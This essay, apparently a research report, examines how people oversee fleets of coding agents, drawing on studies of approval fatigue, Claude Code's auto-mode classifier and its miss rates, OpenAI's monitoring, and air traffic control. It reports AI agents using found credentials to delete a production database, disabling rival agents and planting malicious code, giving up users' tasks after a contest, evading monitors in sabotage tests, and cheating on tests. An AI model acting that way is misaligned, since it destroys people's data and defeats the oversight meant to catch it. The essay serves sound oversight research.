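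The study found no difference in quality between agent-written code and code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. One of its main measures was the share of code deleted within 90 days, which reflects only the faults that somebody noticed. The finding is reassuring about the error rate, but less so about the load on reviewers. If the share of faulty commits stays constant while commits rise fivefold, each engineer has five times as many faults to find.

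All these figures come from one company, which makes the agents it is studying, has a commercial interest in the results, and has not released the underlying data. It also tripled in size within a year. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that one employee described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. Staff at other companies may therefore run fewer agents and leave them waiting for less time.

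A later study, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. This suggests that Anthropic is not the only company rearranging its work, but the interviews cannot establish whether customers' agents also wait 80% of the time.

### Giving one developer a better view

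If attention is the bottleneck, better tools might relieve it without adding a second person. *ParallelPilot* presents such a tool and tests it in a controlled experiment.

The tool has three parts. A planning screen finds which tasks on a list depend on each other or change the same file, and proposes an order for the list. A logger records each session and writes summaries of different lengths. A dashboard shows which agents are running, which have finished and which need an answer. Much of this resembles a planner controller's conflict detection and what-if tools.

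Sixteen developers at the company each worked on two small software projects, a dating app and a social shopping app. They used the tool for one and their ordinary coding assistant for the other. The researchers varied the order of the conditions and which project was done with the tool, so that neither practice nor an easier project would favour one condition. Without the tool, participants could still open several sessions, make plans with the assistant and keep notes.

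Each project had six tickets, or small tasks, and a 20-minute limit. Two tickets required changes to the same file, two had to be done in sequence, and two were independent.

| Measure | Ordinary setup | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Participants who completed all 6 | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
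| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

Throughput rose by 63%, and participants handled about one more agent at their busiest moment. They also reported that they spent less effort tracking the agents and switched between them less. Fourteen of the 16 preferred the tool to their usual way of working.

The increase at peak, from 2.31 agents to 3.25, is about 41%. That is not far below the 60% that some air traffic planners once assumed a second controller would add to sector capacity, although the two figures measure different things. The increase suggests that software can take over a useful part of the planner's job. The effects of the software's three parts can't be separated, because participants had all three at once. Participants also watched a five-minute video on organising parallel work before using the tool, which may have helped on its own.

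The experiment cannot show whether the gain would continue with larger fleets. Because of the shared file and the required sequence, at most four agents could work on the six tickets at once without conflicting. Fifteen of the 16 participants described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. People who have already built their own dashboards might gain less.

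The tool did not significantly improve participants' sense of control or how successful they felt when they tried to redirect an agent. With 16 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement, and these ratings measured how much control people felt they had, which may differ from how much they actually had. But the same sample showed clear gains in throughput and tracking, so any effect on control was probably smaller.

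Participants did not have to review code or merge the agents' changes into a shared version. This made the experiment easier to run, but it removed the part of the job that takes the most judgement. The 63% gain therefore measures only task completion, and a developer who had to read all the additional code afterwards might lose much of that gain.

### Tests in place of reading

Developers who cannot read everything their agents produce look for easier ways to tell whether the work is sound. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. It identifies four kinds of oversight: configuring the agent before giving it a task, planning with it, monitoring it live, and reviewing its work afterwards.

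The first two jobs resemble a planner controller's work, and the third resembles an executive controller's. Reviewing finished code has no close counterpart in air traffic control, because radar shows whether an aircraft has reached its assigned level, whereas code can look correct and still be wrong. Anyone who splits the oversight of agents between two people has to decide which of them reviews the code.

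Developers found agent-written code difficult to review, and one shortcut they adopted was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The interviewees aimed for, in the paper's words, "efficient, not perfect, oversight".

Some developers interviewed for *ParallelPilot* relied on written notes. One caught up with sessions by reading text files of plans and progress, and said, "I'm not looking at code". Another found long logs overwhelming and asked the agents for short summaries.

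Relying on tests and summaries is reasonable when reading everything would take ten weeks' work every week. Tests are better than summaries because they show what the code does, not just what the agent reported. But a test covers only what somebody thought to check, and if the agent writes both the code and the test, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

In the earlier example of the agent that splits customers' addresses into separate columns, a test could confirm that every street, city and postcode had ended up in the right place. It would pass even if the agent had deleted the old column that the invoicing agent still needed. To catch that mistake, somebody has to know about the invoicing agent and write a test for it, ideally before the work starts. A planner would be well placed to do so, though this is an inference.

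Shortcuts are most dangerous when an agent's work is deliberately misleading. *ParallelPilot* cites a study of more than 100 developers working with coding agents, in which 94% failed to detect the agent's sabotage. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. The most common reason for failure was that developers had barely reviewed the code. Most agents are not saboteurs, but the result shows that a person who does not examine the work provides little protection.

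### Whether a second person would help

The strongest argument for separating the roles is that it would help with keeping track of agents. The developers in the *ParallelPilot* interviews most consistently missed agents' questions and errors, the two signals that needed an immediate response, largely because they were absorbed in another session. A person whose only job was to watch the fleet would probably notice these signals sooner, but so would a good dashboard, which would cost less than a salary.

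Judging the work is the larger problem, and a second person's value there is less certain. A fresh reader may spot an assumption that the developer has stopped questioning, but would need time to learn what the task was for, which the developer already knows. Even developers working alone sometimes forgot what they had told one agent by the time they returned from another. If two people gave instructions, each would also need to keep track of what the other had said.

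The Anthropic and *ParallelPilot* results can't settle this question. The Anthropic study describes how existing staff spend their time, and *ParallelPilot* gave new tools to people who still worked alone. The waiting time and throughput figures also don't measure how many harmful changes people catch. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how well people oversee agents' actions, which would address the question more directly.

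Comparing one overseer with a pair would not be enough to answer it. The experiment needs three arrangements, all with the same dashboard and the same 12 agents:

- one developer oversees all 12
- a planner and an executive oversee all 12 together
- two developers oversee six each, without dividing the roles

The comparison between the last two arrangements matters most. A pair will probably catch more problems than one overloaded person, but that might only be because 12 agents are too many for one person. If two developers with six agents each do as well as the planner and the executive, a company should add overseers and keep the roles combined.

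The researchers would plant faults in the agents' work without telling participants where the faults were. Some faults should pass every test, such as a change that breaks another agent's code. Others should involve an agent using access it does not need, or misunderstanding a requirement in a way that its summary doesn't show. The agents' work should also include plenty of sound work that looks suspicious, because otherwise an overseer who stops everything would get a perfect score.

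The main measure would be the share of faults that participants catch before any damage occurs. The researchers should also record how often participants stop sound work, how long agents wait and how many hours people spend in total. To measure control, they should check whether an agent does the right thing after a participant redirects it, instead of relying on how the participant felt about it. Participants would have to review and merge the code, since the extra time might go into those steps.

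Sessions should last several hours and include a quiet stretch followed by a sudden rush, which a 20-minute exercise cannot reproduce. Participants should already know the codebase, or the experiment will mostly measure how fast they learn it. Pairs would also need time to practise together.

The experiment would have to be larger than ParallelPilot's. Suppose two developers working separately catch 50% of the faults, and a planner and executive catch 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 170 planted faults in each arrangement. With 10 faults per session, that means 17 sessions per arrangement, or 85 people if nobody takes part twice. They would actually need somewhat more, because a team that misses one fault is more likely to miss the next.

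## Using AI to pre-screen agents' work

An AI model can act as the planner. In some coding tools, a model checks each action an agent proposes, allows those it judges safe and blocks the rest. This costs much less than a second salary, and the model's checks do not become less careful over a long shift. But if nobody reviews the actions it allows, any unsafe ones it misses will run.

### Why people stop checking

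By default, many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. A developer may answer dozens or hundreds of these requests in a day, nearly all of them harmless. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people keep approving requests but stop paying close attention. People make routine decisions quickly, by habit, and find it hard to switch to careful reasoning in the middle of a task. Every request also interrupts the work they are trying to get done.

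Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests deserve approval, so the high rate alone does not prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do push back when a decision seems worth their time. However, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and nearly half of command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance.

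*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review cannot make up for this, because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code.

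Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the finding gives little reason to think that warnings alone would help. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform and did not aim for a representative sample, so the 61% may not hold for developers in general.

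### How auto mode handles an action

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission requests with a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the original version works.

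Many actions never reach the classifier. Reading and searching files cannot change anything, so those actions run immediately. Edits inside the project folder also run unchecked, because version control keeps earlier versions of the code and lets the developer inspect and reverse the changes. Narrow rules the user has written, such as one allowing a code formatter, still apply. Auto mode sets aside broader rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

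The classifier handles the rest, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project folder and the launch of subagents. Its input consists of the user's messages and the bare commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. As a result, the input does not show where a detail came from. If an agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

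The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons step by step through the same material and makes the final decision. The instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, with some exceptions, and define permission narrowly. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the code) does not authorise deleting a batch of them. The rules also block searching through stored credentials for ones the agent could use. The PocketOS agent did something very similar before it deleted the production database.

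When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. A person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. If no person is available at that point, the program stops. A false alarm therefore usually leads to just one retry, and the developer may never hear of it.

Auto mode covers only part of the planner's job. The classifier checks one agent's action against one user's request. Its input would not show, for example, that another team's invoicing agent reads the column this agent is about to delete.

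### How often it makes mistakes

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | What the figures measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

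The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the share of harmful actions that get through. It examines only actions the first stage flagged, so it can overturn a correct block but cannot catch anything the first stage missed.

This may still be a sensible tradeoff. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions and 10 are harmful. The first stage alone would block about 9 of the harmful actions along with 849 harmless ones. Both stages together would block about 8 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones. If a person had to check every blocked action, using the first stage alone would bring back the many harmless requests that auto mode was meant to end.

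In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had permitted. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

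Other kinds of work can give much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with 128 scenarios that varied how much an action could affect and how risky the setting was. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, or 81%. The figures imply that 51 of the 115 never went to the classifier, because auto mode's rules exempted them. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 it examined. The test's mix of actions differs from an ordinary day's work, so 81% is no better than 17% as a general figure. A company would have to measure the rate on its own agents' tasks.

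### Tests against people

Anthropic later compared auto mode with people approving requests in the usual way. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They stopped the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

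The testers' attention also faded. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. The testers were probably less careful than developers protecting their own systems, because they worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. Still, they would have had to stop more than six times as many dangerous commands to match the classifier. The comparison is with people who clicked out of habit, so it does not show how auto mode would compare with an expert who examined each command.

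Evidence from ordinary use also favors auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing safer work.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of attacks it missed then fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had withheld a set of attacks from Anthropic. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

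### OpenAI's internal monitoring

Auto mode usually returns a blocked action to the agent. OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents instead triages cases by how much attention they need, with human review as the final step.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers followed by human response. The layers are, in order, activation probes (small detectors that read a model's internal numerical state), a reviewer model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The order suggests that checks that need little compute cover a large volume of activity, while slower ones handle the remaining cases.

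According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company monitors all internal work in which Astra models, its most capable at the time, use tools. The monitoring includes the reasoning the models write out as they work. When necessary, the monitoring system pages people who can stop the work. OpenAI paused any work that did not comply with these safeguards until it did.

The people who answer the pages are closer to an executive controller than most Claude Code users in auto mode are, because they can intervene while an agent is running. But answering a page takes time, so paging someone would do little to stop a deletion that takes seconds.

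*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported several previously unknown weaknesses in the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, so checks that rely mainly on that reasoning are now less dependable. In tests that told it to carry out sabotage, the model could sometimes evade the internal monitors, though these tests do not show that it would try this unprompted.

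### Agents that review other agents

Individual developers are building their own second tiers. For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise their agents. The team used the drawings and observations to build a framework of supervision, which they applied to discussions on Reddit. Developers in those discussions coped with the supervisory load by putting more effort into planning, turning repeated guidance into reusable material, and handing supervisory work to other agents.

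The study describes what developers do and was not designed to measure how many faults reviewing agents catch. That number probably depends a lot on how the developer divides the work. In the invented example of the agent that splits customers' addresses into separate columns, one reviewing agent could read the code, a second could run it on a copy of the data, and a third could search the company's other programs for anything that uses the old column. Only the third would find the invoicing agent. Three agents that read the same code with the same instructions would be more likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

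Claude Code also checks work that one agent passes to another. When an agent starts a subagent, the classifier examines the assignment. Without this step, everything in the assignment would look authorised, because the subagent's own checks would treat it as the user's instruction. The classifier then examines the subagent's full record of actions before the results go back, in case something the subagent read had hijacked it. If this check finds a problem, the first agent receives the results with a warning attached.

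### Why a filter catches less than a double check

Suppose an AI screener catches 90% of harmful items, a human reviewer catches 85%, and their mistakes are independent. The reviewer is then as likely to catch a harmful item the screener missed as any other harmful item.

When the screener acts as a filter, the reviewer sees only what it flags. Out of 1,000 harmful items, the screener flags 900 and clears 100, which nobody reviews. The reviewer stops 85% of the 900, or 765. Together they catch 76.5% of the harmful items, less than the reviewer would have caught alone by looking at everything.

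In a double check, the screener and the reviewer both examine every item, and either can stop it. A harmful item gets through only if both miss it, which happens 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% of the time. With the same screener and reviewer, 15 of every 1,000 harmful items get through instead of 235.

Longer chains of screening lose more harmful cases. If four automated layers each passed on 95% of the harmful cases they received, only about 81% would reach a person, who might then dismiss some of them. A company that reports how well its first layer performs should therefore also report how many harmful cases remain after the final review.

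The calculation favours the double check partly because it assumes that the reviewer catches 85% no matter how much there is to read. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands when they had to approve everything. If a filter cut requests enough for reviewers to work carefully and catch 85% of the dangerous commands they saw, the overall rate of 76.5% would be a large improvement. Nobody appears to have measured how much reviewers improve when a filter shortens their queue.

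A screener can also stop more dangerous actions if it can block them by itself. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands without asking the testers, who stopped only 137 of those 937 themselves. If auto mode had instead referred the commands it flagged to the testers, and they had been no more alert than before, only those 137, or 13% of all the dangerous commands, would have been stopped. Where a wrongly blocked action only has to be retried, the screener's block should take effect immediately, and a person should have to approve any exception.

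### When both miss the same things

Independence is a generous assumption. A screener and a reviewer may work from the same incomplete log, and some dangerous commands look innocent to almost anyone. The double check then loses part of its advantage, as these figures for the same 90% and 85% show:

| Share of the screener's misses that the reviewer would also miss | Filter, then reviewer | Both see everything |
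|---|---|---|
| 15% (independent) | 76.5% | 98.5% |
| 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 100% | 85% | 90% |

The filter's figure rises the more its blind spots overlap with the reviewer's, because more of the reviewer's mistakes are then on items the filter has already let through. If the overlap is complete, a second look at the cleared items finds nothing.

Anthropic's study is a rare measurement of how much human reviewers' mistakes overlap with an AI classifier's. The testers stopped 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked, or about 15%, but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. The difference is unlikely to be chance, so the commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people too. Reviewers who were much better overall might make mistakes that overlap less with the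 classifier's.

A pair of air traffic controllers resembles the double check, because the executive controller still monitors every aircraft after the planner has prepared for it. But the two share a radar picture and check each other only when they have time, so the 98.5% figure is not an estimate of how well they do. If an AI screener hides the actions it has cleared, the executive can't check them a second time.

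### Sampling the cleared items

The simplest way to find out what a filter misses is to have people examine a random sample of what it cleared. This does little to stop harm directly. In the example above, the filter clears 100 of 1,000 harmful items. A reviewer who examined 5% of all cleared items would see about five of those 100 and catch about four, raising the overall catch rate from 76.5% to 76.9%.

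The sample's main use is to measure how often the filter clears harmful actions. If reviewers examine 300 cleared actions and find no harm, they can be about 95% confident that the harmful share is below 1%, or a slightly higher limit if they sometimes overlook harm. In a fleet with 10,000 cleared actions a day, that still allows up to 100 harmful ones. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would require examining about 30,000 actions and finding no harm. Random sampling is therefore good at revealing common failures but can easily miss rare ones. It would make sense to sample actions that are hard to undo more heavily.

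OpenAI says it tests its monitoring partly by auditing its internal traffic, so some kind of sampling is already used on AI agents. No one appears to have published how many missed cases such audits find.

Sampling might also keep reviewers in practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* restates a finding about automation that Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are to step in. A reviewer who sees only alarms may lose a sense of what normal work looks like. Including some ordinary actions in the queue could help, though that is an inference.

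### Planting test cases

Testing whether rare failures are caught requires planted cases, which are harmful actions that the company creates and already knows should be flagged. This remedy has the most evidence. Anthropic's study used planted commands to test people, and Apollo used attacks to test the classifier, which led to a version that missed fewer of them. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

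A company should plant test cases at the start of the chain and count how many get all the way through, because testing the screener alone leaves out the reviewer's mistakes. The test must also be harmless. Anthropic changed only the text testers saw, so approving a planted case ran nothing dangerous. A hundred planted cases give a rough estimate. If 10 get through, the true miss rate is probably between about 6% and 17%.

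Planted cases test a screener only on the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant. Auto mode missed 5.7% of the artificial data leaks but 17% of the real actions that went too far. A company that had tested only the leaks would have been too confident in the screener. Companies should add real incidents to the test set as they occur and keep some cases hidden from the people who tune the screener, as Apollo's were.

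### Using a different model, or different evidence

A screener built on the same model as the agent may share its misunderstandings. A model from another company might avoid this, but there is little evidence that it does. Auto mode originally used one Claude model to check the work of Claude agents, and Anthropic did not publish a comparison with another company's model. Two of the developers in Park and colleagues' study worked with two different agents, but this does not show that one agent reviewed the other's work.

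There is better evidence for changing what the screener reads. Anthropic's classifier missed more of the actions that went too far when it also read the agent's explanations and the results of its commands. It missed the fewest when it read only the commands, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Activation probes read the model's internal activations instead of its text. A company with two automated checks could therefore give one the commands and the user's request, and the other the agent's reasoning. The agent's actions might still reveal its intentions even if its reasoning hid them.

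### Actions that always go to a person

A company may not want to rely on a screener's judgement for certain actions. Auto mode now has a category of actions that the classifier is designed never to approve, including sending code or secrets outside the organisation. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

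These categories restore the double check where it matters most. Suppose they contain 40% of harmful items, which both the screener and the reviewer examine, while the rest go through the filter. If their mistakes are independent, the overall catch rate is 0.40 × 98.5% + 0.60 × 76.5%, or about 85%. Choosing the categories well matters more than making them large, because the gain depends on how much of the harm they contain.

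A fixed rule should decide which actions always go to a person. If the screener had to recognise a dangerous action before sending it to a person, it would fail to send the ones it didn't recognise. The database itself can enforce a rule such as "any command that deletes data from the live database".

The list of reserved actions also has to stay short. No trial shows that people examine them more carefully than ordinary requests. The higher rejection rate for plans is encouraging, but people may reject a plan because they dislike its approach, without having checked it for danger. The testers' drop from 17% to 5% came after only about 50 requests. If one person starts to receive that many requests from a single category in a session, the company should narrow the category or take away the agents' permission to attempt those actions.

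## Boundaries between agent fleets

Taking away a permission is also the surest way to set a boundary for one team's agents. Air traffic controllers set their boundaries by procedure instead. Standing agreements cover routine crossings, and a handoff takes effect only when the receiving controller accepts it. Until then, the first controller remains responsible for the aircraft and must keep it out of the next sector, for example by turning it or putting it in a hold.

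Air traffic controllers usually have minutes to sort out a missed call, but an agent can cross from one system into another within a second, too fast for a human overseer to refuse it. Software has to refuse the crossing instead, so a good border for agents is one that software can check.

### What could serve as a sector

No study appears to have compared the possible borders for a fleet, so these ratings are inferences:

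| Border | When work crosses it | Whether software can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Code repository | When a change needs a matching change elsewhere | Yes for editing code, but not for what the code does when it runs |
| Customer account | Rarely in customer support, constantly in maintenance | Yes, if each login covers one customer |
| Kind of task | Often, because one request can involve several kinds | Poorly, because software must judge what an action is for |
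| Set of permissions | When a task needs a system outside the set | Yes, if the agent cannot reach a stronger credential |

A repository border puts agents that edit the same code under one planner. A task in *CooperBench* (2026), a set of tests for coding agents that work together, shows why this helps. One agent adds support for changeable images and the other adds backups, and both have to alter the same saving routine. The features are compatible, but agents that don't know each other's plans could easily write versions that clash. However, an agent that stays inside its own repository can still write code that deletes a database column another team uses.

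A single request can involve several kinds of task that look separate on an organisation chart. Aquino gives the example of an employee who asks a human resources agent about parental leave. The agent explains the policy, calculates eligibility, suggests a plan and starts the leave request. If it gets something wrong, responsibility could lie with human resources, IT, compliance or whoever owns the leave process. Splitting the agent's four steps among four fleets would require three handoffs.

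Boundaries based on permissions are the easiest to enforce, but records of past work can show which systems belong in the same fleet, which a list of permissions does not. Suppose that of last month's 200 tasks, 80 touched only the website, 60 only the customer database and 20 only the invoicing system. Another 30 touched both the database and invoicing, and 10 touched both the website and the database. With one fleet for each system, 40 tasks, or 20%, would have crossed a boundary. If one fleet covered both the database and invoicing, only 10 tasks, or 5%, would have.

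The larger fleet is riskier because a mistaken agent could damage both systems. To limit the damage, each agent's login should give access only to what its current task needs, within the fleet's permissions. If a planner later moves the border to balance the load, the permissions have to change to match.

### A border that existed only on paper

PocketOS had a border between its staging and production environments, but it gave little protection, according to the founder's account in Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS rented its servers and storage from Railway.

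The agent found a token that Crane had created only to add and remove web domains. Railway offered no way to limit a token to one operation or one environment, so this token could also delete any storage volume. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without requiring confirmation. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so the command deleted them too.

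According to Aquino, the volume had the same name in staging and in production, and Crane was watching the agent on his computer. Having him in the executive role made no difference, because the agent finished before he understood what it was doing.

Railway's permission system had no boundary between the two environments, although their names and the project's rules suggested one. The rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unless a user asked, but as Crane puts it, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." Nothing enforced the token's purpose either, which existed only in Crane's memory.

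The agent told Crane, when he asked for an explanation, that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whatever the cause. Crane also has a motive to blame Cursor and Railway rather than his own company, which had left a powerful token in a file that an agent could read. Neither doubt affects the main point, because Railway's system would have accepted the command whatever the agent's reason.

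The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental desks that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping rental companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. The company eventually got its data back, according to a short news item, *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*.

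A staging-only login for the agent would not have been enough, because the agent used a different credential. Every credential an agent can reach must be restricted to the agent's side of the boundary. Railway's tokens could not be restricted this way, so PocketOS would have had to keep them where no agent could read them. It could also have sent the agents' requests through a gateway, a program that holds the token and forwards only permitted commands.

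*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments by who can govern them. In the simplest kind, one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system. In the others, organisations share a set of rules or interact on the open internet with no common authority. PocketOS depended on another company to enforce its most important boundary, even though it seemed to be the simplest kind of deployment, with one agent and one owner. Before choosing boundaries, an organisation should check which ones its suppliers' systems enforce.

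Crane wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to a person. This would work like a handoff between air traffic controllers, since no destructive command would reach production until a person on that side accepted it.

### One thousand agents behind one gateway

Anthropic put a gateway around a far larger fleet. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes 1,000 agents that formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, meaning they wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

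Anthropic had already done this once, in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), published in September. Dozens of agents worked for 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, using a purpose-built platform and some direction from a researcher. The new team worked without either and finished in 28.7 hours, producing a third as much output and a proof one-seventh as long.

Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual machine without internet access. Its only outside connection was a pipe to the gateway, which forwarded requests to the Claude model, a shared code repository and a shared database. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. An agent that came across a stray token, as the PocketOS agent did, could not have sent it to an outside company.

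One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. Anthropic told the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. Each wrote proofs on its own branch of the repository and submitted them to a common main version, where an automatic grader checked them.

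People did most of their work before the run. They chose the problem, broke it into 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and built the sandboxes and checks. They also supplied a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 smaller results from the September proof. During the run, no researcher steered the proof, and the lead received 19 automatic reminders of the time left.

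In the air traffic model's terms, people did the planner's work and software enforced the borders, which were more exact than those of most business tasks. The statements probably helped as much as the sandboxes, because a proved statement works like a standing agreement. Any agent can build on it without reading the proof or consulting the agent that wrote it.

Martin and colleagues call the run a toy experiment, but it is good evidence that a large fleet can work productively inside a strict outer border. Because all 1,000 agents belonged to one team with one goal, it does not show how two fleets with different overseers would interact.

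In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) writes that he once expected people would have to design how groups of agents organise themselves, but now thinks AI can learn to do it. The Fermat run supports this view for work inside a fleet. Results were worse in experiments where agents had conflicting goals or where shared work had no clear owner.

### When agents share the same ground

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three agents had equal access to one system. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at the start that the others existed. The researchers watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

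Every model tested produced a turf war. The agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, a much more capable model, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although Mythos models often locked other agents out first.

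A truce between agents is better than sabotage, but it can also take a decision away from people. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program performed best, and the losers gave up the task their users had set them. In effect, the agents changed the boundaries between their tasks themselves. If only one of them had been able to change the program, the other two would have been blocked immediately and could have asked a person which language to use. The same arrangement would suit two fleets that share a database, with one allowed to change the database's structure and the other having to request changes.

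Separate territories also have a drawback, because agents that keep to their own files do less shared work. Anthropic also had groups of agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game. When groups grew from 10 agents to 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 merged a much smaller share of their proposed changes. Their 80-agent groups proposed 876 and 980 changes and left most of them unfinished, often because the changes conflicted. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged a large share of its changes while its agents worked in shared files.

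In one version of the game experiment, a single agent acted as chief executive and assigned the work. This made little difference, and all the games were bad. The Fermat team also had a leader, so its success probably came more from exact statements, automatic checking and a newer model than from the hierarchy.

Some shared resources are easy to overlook. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. They began requesting a turn 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted. Permissions alone would not have prevented this, since every agent was entitled to ask. Fleets that share a service also need separate quotas, so that one cannot crowd out the other. The Fermat team gave each agent its own virtual machine for a related reason. On a single shared machine, more than half of Anthropic's 100-agent runs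 had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

### How cheating crosses a border

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from work they are allowed to read. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could fail the test or report it.

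Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record that showed teammates' code and labelled it accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it cheated anyway. The rejected code still showed them a way to pass the test. The filters described in the previous section could have the same problem, because a blocked action can do harm as an example if other agents can read it.

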